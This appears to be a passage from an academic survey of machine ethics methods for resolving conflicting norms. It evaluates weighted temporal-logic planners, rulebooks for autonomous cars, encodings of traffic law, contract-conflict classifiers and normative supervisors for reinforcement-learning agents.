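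Broken glass is more serious because it remains in the room and injures the person each time he enters. In the third scenario, the robot cannot warn him. The penalty for ignoring the glass for one step is at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. Vacuuming it damages the robot, but the penalty is only 200, so the robot vacuums up the glass.

In the last scenario the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone. Reaching him takes one step, after which he is still talking with probability 0.8, so the expected cost of interrupting him is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The robot would then leave the glass, which breaks the cleaning norm forever and costs 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

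All four results are reasonable, but they do not show that earlier approaches fail, because Kasenberg and Scheutz did not run any earlier approach on the same scenarios. A plain ranking of the norms (people's safety, then damage, then interruptions, then cleaning) gives the same verdicts for the puddle, for the glass when the robot cannot warn anyone, and for the phone call if the warning cannot wait. The person on the phone does not change rooms during the call, so the robot might have been able to wait until he hung up, but the paper does not say what penalty, if any, waiting would carry. Only the recharging scenario clearly needs more than a ranking, and it involves a single norm and a limited battery rather than a conflict between norms.

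### How easily the verdict flips

The planner never collapses, and it always reaches a decision unless two options have exactly the same cost. The remaining questions are whether its decisions are arbitrary and whether it can miss a conflict.

Kasenberg and Scheutz did not report what happens when the numbers change, but their formula for the phone call makes this easy to calculate. The first row of the table uses their weights and discount factor.

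| Cleaning weight | Discount factor | Warn and leave the glass | Vacuum the glass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 103.96 | 200 | warn |
| 3 | 0.99 | 303.96 | 200 | vacuum |
| 1 | 0.995 | 203.98 | 200 | vacuum |
| 1 | 0.999 | 1,004.00 | 200 | vacuum |

The verdict flips once the cleaning weight passes 1.96. A designer who has set the injury weight at 40,000 probably has no reason to give cleaning a weight of 1 rather than 2. The order of the four norms and the facts about the glass, the person and the phone are the same with either weight.

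The discount factor is harder to defend, because it does not represent anyone's view of what matters. Kasenberg and Scheutz introduced it to keep the sums finite, and called the validity of discounting future wrongs "debatable". With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation a hundred steps ahead counts about 37 per cent as much as the same violation now. If the robot makes one decision per second, a hundred steps take less than two minutes. At 0.99999, the penalty for leaving a room dirty forever would be 100,000, which is more than the penalty for injuring someone for one step.

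They considered two alternatives. The planner could add up undiscounted costs over a fixed number of steps, but then the best action depends on that number. In the phone-call case, warning the person has the lower total cost over 195 steps, while vacuuming has the lower total cost over 197. The planner could instead minimise the long-run average cost per step, but a temporary violation does not affect that average, however serious it is. The robot would therefore vacuum up the glass, because the damage lasts only one step.

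How a norm is worded also matters, because the penalty depends on how long a violation lasts. Suppose the care home gives reporting a weight of 3 and privacy a weight of 5, and a patient falls and asks the robot not to tell anyone. If the reporting norm is always(fall → eventually(report)), the robot can suspend it for the single step in which the fall occurs, and the automaton never registers the fall. The penalty for this is 3, while the penalty for disclosing the fall is 5, so the robot keeps quiet. If the norm is instead "once a patient has fallen, the nurse must know", the robot violates it at every step until it reports. The penalty for never reporting is then 3 / (1 − 0.99) = 300, so the robot tells the nurse.

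The same ambiguity affects the vacuum robot. It receives a penalty of 200 for damage only once, although it cannot regain lost health. If "damaged" meant having lost health at any time, the penalty for vacuuming the glass would be 200 / (1 − 0.99) = 20,000, and the robot would not vacuum it even with a cleaning weight of 3. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) acknowledged that how bad it is to break a real moral norm probably does not depend mainly on how long the violation lasts, and thought that their method could accommodate other measures.

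As with earlier methods, whether the planner finds an indirect conflict depends on what the designer enters. Each state of the world has a list of the statements that are true in it. If every state in which the robot has reported a fall also lists "disclosed", the planner takes the breach of privacy into account. If the designer leaves "disclosed" out, the planner doesn't count reporting the fall as a breach of privacy.

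### Limits that the authors acknowledged

Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledged other weaknesses in the planner. The most serious is that its running time and memory grow exponentially with the number of norms. If each norm's automaton has only two states, ten norms multiply the number of states by up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Each action also becomes 1,024 actions, one for every combination of norms to keep or suspend. The planner may then have to evaluate about a million times as many state-action pairs as it would without norms. Greedy rankings and conflict graphs can handle hundreds of norms, so in this respect the earlier approaches are better suited to the real domains where Kasenberg and Scheutz claimed these approaches fail.

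The planner requires the exact probability of every outcome. It can account for a 5 per cent chance of getting back to the dock only if someone has worked out that figure. It also assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of the world, including what happens in other rooms, whereas a real care robot might not detect that a patient has fallen.

The planner's norms and weights have to be supplied in advance. A new norm requires a new plan, whereas some of the earlier run-time methods were designed for norms that appear and disappear while agents are running. The planner also controls only one agent. The person in the scenarios moves at random, unlike a colleague with duties of his own. If two care robots could both report a fall, each might leave it to the other to break the promise of privacy. Extending the planner to several agents was left as future work, so the 2018 proposal does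 not cover the multi-agent systems for which many of the earlier methods were built.

Finally, all the evidence comes from small simulations. Kasenberg and Scheutz accurately described the work as a proof of concept, but their planner has no more evidence from real domains than the approaches they called insufficient for such domains.

### Learning the weights

If people cannot justify the weights, a program might infer them from how people behave when norms conflict. Kasenberg and Scheutz developed a method for this in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*. Given a list of norms and a record of someone's actions, the program searches for the weights that would make the planner act most like that person.

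They tested it on a grid of nine cells. The agent starts at the bottom left and should spend its time in a "good" cell at the top left, but a "bad" cell lies between the two. Each move succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the agent in another direction. The agent's route depends on how many times heavier the norm against the bad cell is than the norm for the good one:

| Ratio of the weights | What the agent does |
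|---|---|
| below about 1.82 | goes straight through the bad cell |
| 1.82 to 9.5 | goes round it through the centre |
| 9.5 to 14 | keeps to the far side of the grid |
| above 14 | gives up on the good cell |

For each of the four patterns, the program received ten demonstrations of ten steps each and two misleading norms, to stay out of the good cell and to stay in the bad one. It identified the correct pattern every time and reproduced the demonstrator's behaviour exactly in three cases. In the fourth, where the demonstrator had given up on the good cell, the program gave some weight to one of the misleading norms and chose wrong actions in some cells.

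The learned weights were less accurate. When the true weights were equal, for example, the learned weight of the norm against the bad cell was half that of the norm for the good one. This makes no difference on the grid, since both ratios are below 1.82. But the learned weights are meant to decide new conflicts, and in another setting the behaviour might change at a ratio between those two. Kasenberg and Scheutz expected more varied demonstrations to help. They also suggested that an agent could invent dilemmas and ask people what they would do.

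Learned weights could make a verdict less arbitrary. If the care robot learned its weights by watching how experienced nurses treat secrets, the home would have a reason for using them. But the program has to assume that its demonstrators act as well as possible by their own norms. The tests used the planner itself as the demonstrator, whereas people make mistakes and behave badly. Arnold and colleagues had made this point against inverse reinforcement learning. Their example was a shopper who values a trinket at 60 dollars, can buy it for 30, and pays a penalty of 100 if he is caught stealing it. Stealing is more profitable when the risk of being caught is below about 30 per cent, so a program that watched such shoppers would learn to steal. Arnold and colleagues conceded that any method of learning morality by observation has this problem, including their own.

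The method also inherits the planner's exponential running time. Kasenberg and Scheutz wrote that this makes it impractical on real systems and called for research into faster ways to resolve norm conflicts.

### Priorities and explanations

Later versions of the planner compare violations differently. Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, gave each norm a priority level as well as a weight. The planner trades norms off by weight within a level, but avoiding any number of lower-level violations can't justify a higher-level one. The vacuum robot could then never injure someone to keep the floor clean, whatever the discount factor. But strict priorities bring back a weakness of rankings, because even a tiny risk to a higher-level norm again outweighs everything below it.

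The 2020 version also replaced the cost per time step with a record of whether the agent has satisfied or violated each norm, so how long a violation lasts no longer matters. In the phone-call case, the last scenario of the 2018 paper, the cost of leaving the glass forever would be 1 instead of 100, and the decision to warn the person would no longer depend on the discount. In the paper's first scenario, however, the first mess would permanently violate the norm "keep all rooms clean at all times", and the robot would then have no reason to clean anything unless the designer rewrote the norm.

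In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues partly addressed this by counting how many objects a violation involves, so stealing two items is worse than stealing one. Their robot shops for an owner who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one. The rule against stealing takes priority over the rule to bring everything home, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch.

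The robot can answer questions about this choice. When asked why it did not bring both items, it says that it could have bought one and stolen the other, and names the more important rule this would have broken. When asked why it bought the glasses, it says that it could have bought the watch instead without breaking a more important rule. The two options were tied, so the robot chose arbitrarily, but the owner can learn this from the answer and give the robot a preference for next time. In an evaluation, human judges found these answers more intelligible than simpler variants and trusted the robot more to follow norms.

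The explanations work by comparing what the robot did with what it could have done, and they require every action to have only one possible outcome. Kasenberg and Scheutz had criticised earlier logics for making the same assumption. On a poster for the 2020 paper, Kasenberg and colleagues listed adapting the method to uncertain environments as future work and described the planner as "impractical for nontrivial domains".

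### Looking for a way out

An agent that weighs violations against each other assumes it must commit one. Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues questioned this assumption in *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). In a quasi-dilemma, every course of action the agent knows of violates some moral requirement, but the agent has not ruled out a better course. In their example, a train's brakes have failed and it is about to hit five workers. A switch would divert it onto a track with one worker. The driver has ten seconds and a cabin full of buttons and levers, one of which might save everybody.

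The agent may lack a solution because there are too many possible plans to examine, or because it does not know some fact about its surroundings. In the first case, it can keep searching until it has just enough time left to carry out the least bad plan it has found. In the second, it may have to experiment, which is riskier because it can make matters worse or destroy the solution. Shouting and waving at the workers, however, is unlikely to do harm, and the agent may be obliged to try it.

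Kasenberg and colleagues counted the 2018 planner among the systems that do not face this problem, because its simulated worlds are small enough for people to establish whether a solution exists. In a real nursing home, nobody could list every option. OWL-POLAR might suggest that the robot ask the patient to release it from its promise. The planner could include this request in a plan only if the designer had defined it as an action and estimated how likely the patient is to agree. OWL-POLAR, too, can only combine actions that someone has described.

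The group also came to doubt whether a formula can capture everything people expect of a norm. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz argued that no proposal in machine ethics, whether based on logic or data, had yet considered how to capture the spirit of a norm as well as its letter. A weighted formula records how important each norm is but not its purpose, and the right way to resolve a conflict can depend on that purpose, as it did for the partygoer and the fallen patient.

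## Tests on traffic codes and contracts, 2017 to 2026

Nearly all the norms discussed so far come from examples that researchers made up to illustrate a method. Traffic codes and commercial contracts are a harder test because they were written for people, without formal logic in mind. To apply a formal method to such a text, someone has to translate it into formal norms, find the norms that conflict, and choose between them. Kasenberg and Scheutz's claim that earlier approaches are insufficient in real domains mostly concerns what happens once two norms conflict.

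An ordinary traffic case is enough to compare the methods. An automated car comes up behind a car that has broken down on a two-way road with a solid centre line. Many human drivers would cross the line once they saw nothing coming, whether or not the law allowed it.

### How a traffic code ranks its own rules

Dutch traffic law resembles that of other European countries. It consists of a statute, the Road Traffic Act, and a lower regulation that contains most of the detailed rules. These rules can conflict, but the regulation includes priorities of its own:

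- Traffic signs prevail over general traffic rules, and temporary signs prevail over permanent ones.
- Traffic lights prevail over signs about giving way.
- If rules set different speed limits, the lowest limit applies.
- Instructions from police officers and other authorised officials prevail over signs and rules.

If a police officer stops a driver in the middle of a junction, the driver therefore knows to obey, even though another article forbids blocking junctions. The drafters also put general rules and their exceptions in separate provisions, so lex specialis gives the result they intended.

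Courts fill some of the remaining gaps. Dutch law requires drivers who reverse, change lanes or make other special manoeuvres to give way to all other traffic, but the legislation did not settle whether this duty outranked the ordinary rules on giving way. In 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court decided that it did. In defeasible deontic logic, a programmer can represent such a ruling by adding a priority.

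Writing the priorities into the rules as exceptions makes a car's behaviour easier to check. For example, the duty to keep to the right-hand lane then applies unless the driver is in a motorway traffic jam or an official directs otherwise.

The statute's general clause is harder to apply. It forbids behaviour that endangers or impedes traffic, and it overrides the detailed rules because it belongs to the higher law. If a driver is stuck behind the broken-down car, crossing the line might endanger oncoming drivers, while waiting might hold up the traffic behind. Both prohibitions are in the same sentence of the statute, so neither is higher, later or more specific than the other. Drivers decide by judging how far ahead they can see and how long the car is likely to stay there. A fixed ranking of danger over delay would be too crude, since almost any driving involves some danger.

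Extreme caution is not always legal either. In 2015 police in California stopped one of Google's self-driving cars for doing 24 miles per hour in a 35 zone, with traffic queued behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 for safety. California forbids driving so slowly that it impedes normal traffic, unless the low speed is necessary for safety, so whether the car broke the law depended on what "necessary" meant on that road.

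Dutch law contains many such terms. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible", avoid "unnecessary" noise, and stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to reasonably stop. Other rules are clear to people but require a car to recognise unusual things, such as the motorised funeral processions that other traffic must not cut across. None of these difficulties comes from a contradiction between rules.

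### Rulebooks that leave some rules unranked

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the company nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a score, which is 0 if the outcome obeys the rule and higher for worse violations. For a speed limit, the score can be the number of seconds a car spends above 45 kilometres per hour, so a car that has to speed to avoid a crash will slow down again as soon as it can.

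A rulebook is a set of such rules with a priority order that may be incomplete. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less than y does. If all the rules are in a single order, the car compares two outcomes by the highest-ranked rule on which they differ.

One of their examples fits the stopped car if its lane boundary is the solid line and there is just enough room to squeeze past. They consider four paths:

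| Path | Blocked | Crosses the line | Too close to the stopped car |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind | yes | no | yes |
| b: squeeze past in the lane | no | no | yes |
| c: cross the line | no | yes | no |
| d: cross the line on a longer path | no | yes | no |

Being blocked is the worst violation. The rules on lane keeping and clearance both rank below it, with no order between them, and a preference for short paths comes last. The comparison runs as follows:

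1. Paths b, c and d are all better than a, because only a leaves the car blocked.
2. Path c is better than d, because it violates the same rules and is shorter.
3. Paths b and c are incomparable, because b comes too close to the stopped car, c crosses the line, and neither rule outranks the other.

Censi and colleagues consider this gap in the priorities useful because a regulator can leave open whatever it has no view on. The developer then adds priorities until every choice is settled. In a planning experiment with a stationary vehicle, the planner stayed inside the lane when lane keeping ranked above clearance, and crossed the lane boundary when the ranking was reversed. Both choices are defensible, but cars from two manufacturers could treat the same boundary differently. If the stopped car fills the whole lane, passing it without crossing the boundary would cause a collision, so a top-ranked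 rule against collisions makes crossing the best way past.

However, the same ranking would let the car cross a solid line to pass a queue at a red light, because it is blocked there too. To prevent this, the designer has to define "blocked" so that it covers a breakdown but excludes a queue that will soon move. The car then has to detect why the vehicle ahead has stopped, which may be hard to tell from behind.

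Rulebooks also have the same weakness under uncertainty as other strict rankings. If the collision rule scores expected damage, the car may never pass, because a lorry might come round the bend. The designer can treat risks below some threshold as zero, but must choose the threshold separately because the priority order does not determine it.

Another experiment shows how much can depend on the way rules are ranked. A car travelling at 9.5 metres per second detects two vehicles 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards it. It needs about 13 metres to stop, so it will hit one of them. With a single rule against collisions, the planner swerves into the opposite lane, where the car has more room to brake and hits the vehicle there at a lower speed. If a separate, higher-ranked rule prohibits collisions that would be the car's fault, the planner keeps it in its lane, where it crashes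 at a higher speed.

Since the priority is strict, any reduction in blameworthy damage outweighs any increase in damage that is someone else's fault. A manufacturer worried about lawsuits might favour this ranking, but an injured passenger would probably object. Censi and colleagues wrote that public debate and regulation, not engineers, should determine such priorities. They regarded the order of their rule groups as open to discussion, except that human safety must come first.

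Their production code had about 15 rules for a limited area of operation. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, arranged in roughly a dozen ranked groups. Ranking twelve groups instead of 200 separate rules reduces the number of pairs to compare from 19,900 to 66. A designer must still decide how to handle rules within a group, and one option is to add their violations together using weights. In a third experiment, on changing lanes near a junction, the choice of one such weight altered the car's path, so the weights need the same justification as those in Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner.

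The three experiments show that changing a rulebook changes the planned path in the expected way. Censi and colleagues did not ask drivers or traffic lawyers whether they agreed with any of the paths.

### Queensland's overtaking rules and the judgment of drivers

A group that included Guido Governatori did make such a comparison. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, encoded the Australian state's overtaking rules, numbered 140 to 145, in defeasible deontic logic. Rule 140 forbids a driver to overtake unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. They wrote it as a prohibition and an exception:

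- r140: ⇒ F(overtake)
- r140exc: clear_view ∧ can_safely_overtake ⇒ P(overtake)
- r140exc > r140

The prohibition has no condition, so it applies by default. If the car lacks evidence of a clear view, the exception does not apply and overtaking remains forbidden.

The same pattern works for the broken-down car. Suppose that the code forbids crossing a solid line, but permits it in order to pass an obstruction if the driver has a clear view and can do so safely:

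- r1: solid_line ⇒ F(cross)
- r2: obstruction ∧ clear_view ∧ safe ⇒ P(cross)
- r2 > r1

On a straight, empty road both rules apply, but r2 defeats r1, so the car may cross. Just before a bend there is no clear view, so only r1 applies and the car must wait. If the code contained no exception, the car would have to wait on the straight road too, perhaps for a long time. That result would follow correctly from the law, so avoiding it would require changing the law or letting the car break it.

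Since r2 only permits crossing, the car also needs a goal, such as reaching its destination, to make it cross.

The logic in this example is short, and most of the work is deciding when "obstruction", "clear view" and "safe" apply. Bhuiyan and colleagues used two formal descriptions, one of the car's behaviour and one of its surroundings, which together contain 63 classes of things and 96 properties. They wrote 694 queries to determine from these data whether each condition in the rules held. For instance, they defined a safe distance as a calculated number of metres. A driving simulator supplied new data every 0.05 seconds, and the program checked the rules each time.

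The program classed a whole manoeuvre as illegal if it found a violation at any moment. In one example, the car took 11.1 seconds to overtake another vehicle, which gave 222 moments to check. The manoeuvre failed because the car did not keep a safe distance from approaching traffic at a single moment. This rule makes the program sensitive to faulty data, since one bad reading is enough to fail a manoeuvre. If each check had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the program would wrongly fail about 89 per cent of manoeuvres of that length. Real errors would probably occur in clusters, which would lower this figure.

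To test the program, Bhuiyan and colleagues designed 40 simulated manoeuvres in eight overtaking scenarios. Sixteen were clearly legal or illegal. The other 24 were borderline, with values close to a threshold. If the calculated safe distance was 10 metres, for example, a car might keep 9 or 11 metres away in a borderline case and 1 or 20 in a clear one. Thirty-two licensed drivers, eight of them driving instructors, watched videos and made 400 judgments. When they thought a manoeuvre was illegal, they also gave a reason.

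| | Agreement on legality | Agreement on the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | about 84% | about 86% |
| Borderline cases | about 59% | about 59% |

The result for clear cases is encouraging, although drivers still disagreed with the program in roughly one judgment in six. Some participants did not know the law. A few, including instructors, objected to overtaking on the left, which Queensland allows. The drivers' judgments are therefore weak evidence about the program, whether they agree with it or not. A panel of traffic lawyers or magistrates would have been a better standard for legality.

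Bhuiyan and colleagues took the low agreement on borderline cases as a sign that they really were borderline. That may be true, but it means they counted high agreement as a success in one group of cases and accepted low agreement in the other. They could have separated the two explanations by measuring how often the drivers agreed with each other. If most drivers had accepted a 9-metre gap that the program rejected, the program's threshold would have been wrong, whereas an even split would have shown that the rule itself is vague.

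Of the 122 disagreements about legality, 95 concerned borderline manoeuvres. These differed from the clear cases only in how close the car came to a threshold, since the rules and their priorities were the same. This suggests that vagueness caused more trouble than conflict between rules. But the experiment was not designed to compare the two, because manoeuvres were placed near the thresholds by design and there was no set of cases in which two rules clashed without a priority between them.

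Other groups have formalised parts of traffic law. According to Bhuiyan and colleagues, Esterle and colleagues expressed German rules for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic and tested them on a public dataset. Alves and colleagues checked a model of a car against British junction rules in three scenarios. Good results on overtaking or junctions do not show how a complete code would behave, because parts that different groups have encoded separately can conflict with each other.

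### Conflicts between the clauses of a contract

Unlike traffic codes, contracts have no shared set of priorities, and a company may sign thousands of them, so finding conflicts is a larger part of the problem. Aires, Granada and colleagues tried to find conflicts directly in the English text, without first translating clauses into logic, in *Classifying Norm Conflicts using Learned Semantic Representations* (2019).

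They distinguished four types of conflict:

- Two nearly identical clauses use different modalities, such as "may be amended" and "shall not be amended".
- Two clauses with different modalities also have different wording.
- Two clauses have the same modality but differ in the action or its details, such as who pays for returned goods.
- A condition or exception in one clause clashes with what the other requires.

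Their dataset contained 228 pairs of conflicting clauses and 11,329 pairs without a conflict. They found no large public collection of actual conflicts, so they extended an earlier dataset of 111 conflicts. The 117 new conflicts, which include every example of the third and fourth types, are artificial. For each one, a web tool picked and copied a clause from a contract, and a volunteer edited the copy until it conflicted with the original.

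Aires and colleagues did not check the volunteers' work, and some of the examples they print are doubtful. In one pair, the first clause requires a company to supply a prototype by 1 May 1998, and the second requires the same prototype by 12 June. The company can obey both by delivering it by 1 May. In another pair, one clause requires a facility to meet all legal standards, and the other requires this only if the parties have agreed to it beforehand. Meeting the standards satisfies both. Neither pair is a norm conflict, although a lawyer would want to know about both because the parties may later argue about which clause they meant.

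The program worked in three steps:

1. It turned each clause into a list of numbers by averaging numerical representations of its words, which it had learned from Wikipedia.
2. It joined the two lists for each pair of clauses.
3. A standard classifier, called a support vector machine, learned from labelled pairs to tell the types of conflict apart.

The program classified 70 per cent of test pairs correctly when the options were the four conflict types and "no conflict". An earlier program by Aires and Meneguzzi scored 63 per cent on the same task. About half of the pairs had no conflict, so always answering "no conflict" would have scored about 50 per cent. When the test included only conflicting pairs, the new program identified the type with 77 per cent accuracy.

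These figures are hard to transfer to a real contract, where compatible pairs vastly outnumber conflicting ones. On the simpler task of deciding only whether two clauses conflict, Aires and Meneguzzi reported 84 per cent accuracy in 2017. A program with that accuracy on both kinds of pair, run on the full 2019 dataset, would find about 192 of the 228 conflicts and raise about 1,813 false alarms, so about nine out of ten warnings would be wrong. A lawyer might still prefer checking the roughly 2,000 flagged pairs to reading all 11,557, but would soon distrust the warnings.

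The volunteers made the conflicts by editing copies of clauses, which may also have made them easier to find. An edited copy usually looks much like its original, whereas two clauses picked at random from a contract seldom look alike. A program could therefore score well by detecting near-copies, whatever the clauses mean. Aires and colleagues found signs of this in the earlier program, which compared clauses letter by letter and tended to report a conflict when both began with the same characters. Their own program uses the words' meanings, but averaging them discards word order, which can determine who owes what to whom.

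None of the four types covers indirect conflicts. Aires and colleagues quote an example from the legal scholar Seyed-Ali Sadat-Akhavi, in which a state must replace the rails on a line and must not hamper the transport of goods on it. Recognizing the conflict requires knowing that trains cannot run while workers replace the rails. Careful readers are more likely to overlook such a conflict than one between a "may" clause and a "shall not" clause, so a test without indirect conflicts leaves out much of what a useful program would have to find.

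The 2019 figures don't show what current systems can do with a contract, because large language models have since changed how programs read text. A more capable system would still need a better test, with naturally occurring conflicts that lawyers had confirmed. The 2019 work also left conflict resolution to future research, so it provides no evidence on how well a program can choose between two clauses. The parties to a contract may not want a program to choose, because they can amend the text before signing.

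### Translating written rules into formal norms

For both the rulebooks and the Queensland encoding, people had to interpret the law before a program could apply it. The Queensland coders first divided each sentence into statements that could be true or false, such as "the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic". They then identified what the sentence obliged, forbade or permitted, separated its conditions from its conclusion, and wrote the result as rules with priorities. Every step involved choices that another team might have made differently.

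Witt and colleagues (2021) examined how a team of coders turned copyright legislation into formal rules and found that the encodings varied greatly in form. The coders agreed considerably more when they shared a method and a naming convention. In *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, Bhuiyan, Governatori and Saqi proposed and evaluated a method for encoding legislation in defeasible deontic logic.

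Differences in how coders formalise rules can change which conflicts a program finds. If two coders name the same manoeuvre differently, a program that compares names will miss a conflict between their rules. If both write "pass" but one means overtaking a moving car and the other means driving round a parked one, the program may report a conflict that does not exist. An apparent conflict in a formal rule book can therefore come from the translation, and a consistent formal version does not prove that the original text has no conflicts.

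Exceptions are especially laborious to translate. A breakdown may justify crossing a solid line, an approaching lorry cancels that justification, and a police officer holding back the lorry restores it. Written law leaves many such steps to common sense. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) observed that users of systems with explicit norms often have to write those norms by hand, and that finding the reasons that suspend or reinstate a norm can be even harder. He warned that this could severely limit where such systems are useful, and proposed an algorithm to extract the reasons automatically.

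The main difficulties in the traffic work were deciding what a vague term meant, recognising the situation on the road, and agreeing on priorities that no law had settled. Logical inconsistency was a smaller obstacle, because the Dutch code itself ranks many of its conflicting rules, and defeasible logic and rulebooks can both represent such rankings without normative explosion. Kasenberg and Scheutz were right that existing methods were insufficient for real driving, but explosion was at most a minor reason. Their complaint about certainty is more relevant, since both a clear view and a safe distance depend on what might happen next.

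Aires and colleagues showed that a program can recognise many conflicts that people have inserted into contracts. They did not show how often real contracts contain conflicts or how many of those conflicts lawyers miss, and both questions are still open.

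## Learning agents and language models under conflicting norms, 2018 to 2026

The program for Queensland's overtaking rules checked whether a simulated car's manoeuvres followed them but did not drive the car. Guido Governatori, one of its designers, also helped to build a program that applies defeasible deontic logic while a reinforcement learning agent chooses its next action. Kasenberg and Scheutz had objected that an agent trained only on rewards has no norms it could cite. From 2021, a group at the Vienna University of Technology still used such an agent but gave it a separate set of written norms.

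### A logic engine that filters actions

Their agent uses Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. For each state s and action a, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect if it takes a in s and acts as well as it can afterwards. When a leads to a new state s′ and earns a reward R, the agent corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(R + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

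The learning rate α determines how far one experience shifts the estimate, and γ is a discount factor, as in the 2018 planner. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The update doesn't need the outcome probabilities that Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner requires, because common outcomes correct the estimate more often than rare ones.

In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, placed a "normative supervisor" between a trained learner and its actions. At every step:

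1. The agent sends the supervisor its current state and its possible actions.
2. The supervisor translates the state into facts and the norms into defeasible rules.
3. A theorem prover works out which actions the rules require or forbid.
4. The supervisor removes the actions that would break a norm, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player eats food pellets in a maze and loses if a ghost catches him. After he eats a power pellet, the ghosts become scared and he can eat them for 200 points each. "Vegan" Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. The agent only chooses directions, so the designer also has to write constitutive norms, which define when one act counts as another. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is within reach to the north. The care robot would need a similar norm stating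 that reporting a fall counts as disclosing it.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, ran 1,000 games for each of several sets of norms. These results are for an agent that had learned to hunt scared ghosts:

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 1.74 |
| eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.043 |
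| eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0.79 (none blue) |
| eat no ghosts, avoid the power pellets | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0 |
| eat no ghosts, avoid the areas around the power pellets | 0% | −175.0 | 0 |

The vegan norm lowered the agent's score but hardly reduced its wins. An earlier learner by Noothigattu and colleagues (2019), which had learned the restriction in training, ate about as few ghosts. The supervisor therefore helps less by improving the agent's behavior than by letting people read the norms and change them without retraining the agent.

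Its weakness appears in the last two rows. The agent trained without the filter and does not plan around it. When the supervisor removes the best action, the agent takes the second best, which may be to stand still, and it can stay there until a ghost catches it. In the last row, the agent could not win, because the forbidden areas held food pellets it needed.

The supervisor's theorem prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average to reach its conclusions, rarely with more than 50 rules to process, whereas the 2018 planner's running time grows exponentially with the number of norms. But the supervisor has to run before every action, so Neufeld and colleagues expected its use to be limited where an agent must process a lot of data very quickly.

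### When every action breaks a norm

Vegan Pac-Man sometimes has a scared ghost on either side of him in a corridor. The supervisor forbids any action that could reasonably lead to eating a ghost, so it forbids moving either way and also standing still. It then looks for the lesser evil. For each action, it supposes that the action is obligatory and counts how many rules apply and how many this supposition defeats:

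score = rules applied − rules defeated

The agent takes the action with the highest score, and the learned Q-values break ties. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicting commands in the Vedas. His principle was to prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

When a conflict is settled by counting rules, the outcome depends on how people have divided up the norms, as it did with the largest conflict-free set. Suppose the nursing home forbids the care robot to disclose a patient's secret and also forbids it to leave the nurse uninformed of a fall. Telling the nurse and keeping quiet then score equally, but splitting the privacy norm in two would make the robot keep quiet.

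If the home instead writes the duty to report as an obligation, the supervisor may not treat the evening as a conflict. Without a priority between them, the rules on reporting and privacy block each other. The supervisor would then permit both actions, because it permits anything neither obligatory nor forbidden. It would record no violation, and the robot would do whatever its training had rewarded. The Pac-Man tests include no such conflict between unranked norms, and Neufeld and colleagues left norms that need more elaborate conflict resolution to future work.

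One test added a contrary-to-duty obligation that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, he must do so standing still. This has the same form as Forrester's gentle murderer. In a position recorded from an earlier game, where no action complied with the vegan norm, the added obligation led the supervisor to recommend only stopping. The supervisor can therefore still guide an agent that cannot avoid a violation.

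Another variant permitted Pac-Man to eat any ghost once he had broken the vegan norm. In 1,000 games, the agent broke the norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues thought the prospect of extra points had drawn the agent into positions where it could not avoid eating a ghost. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the agent ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games under the plain vegan norm, and a difference between 43 and 55 could easily be chance.

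### Turning violations into penalties

An agent can learn to take its norms into account when planning if breaking them affects its training. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, had the theorem prover supply a second reward of −1 for forbidden actions and 0 for all others. The agent keeps separate Q-values for points and for violations. It can combine them with a weight, or it can select the actions with the fewest expected violations and then choose the one expected to earn the most points.

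Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty does not affect which courses of action minimize violations, since multiplying every penalty by the same number does not change how the courses of action rank. The designer therefore has one less number to justify than with the 2018 planner, where the weight of each norm could change the outcome. But the proof holds only because every violation carries the same penalty, so the method cannot treat an injury as worse than an interruption.

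The test used a tiny version of Pac-Man with one ghost on a grid of fifteen cells. The agent had a duty to be benevolent, and constitutive norms stated that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. After 9,000 training games, each agent played 1,000 more:

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| no norms | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
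| supervisor only | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0 |
| penalties only | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 |
| both | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 |

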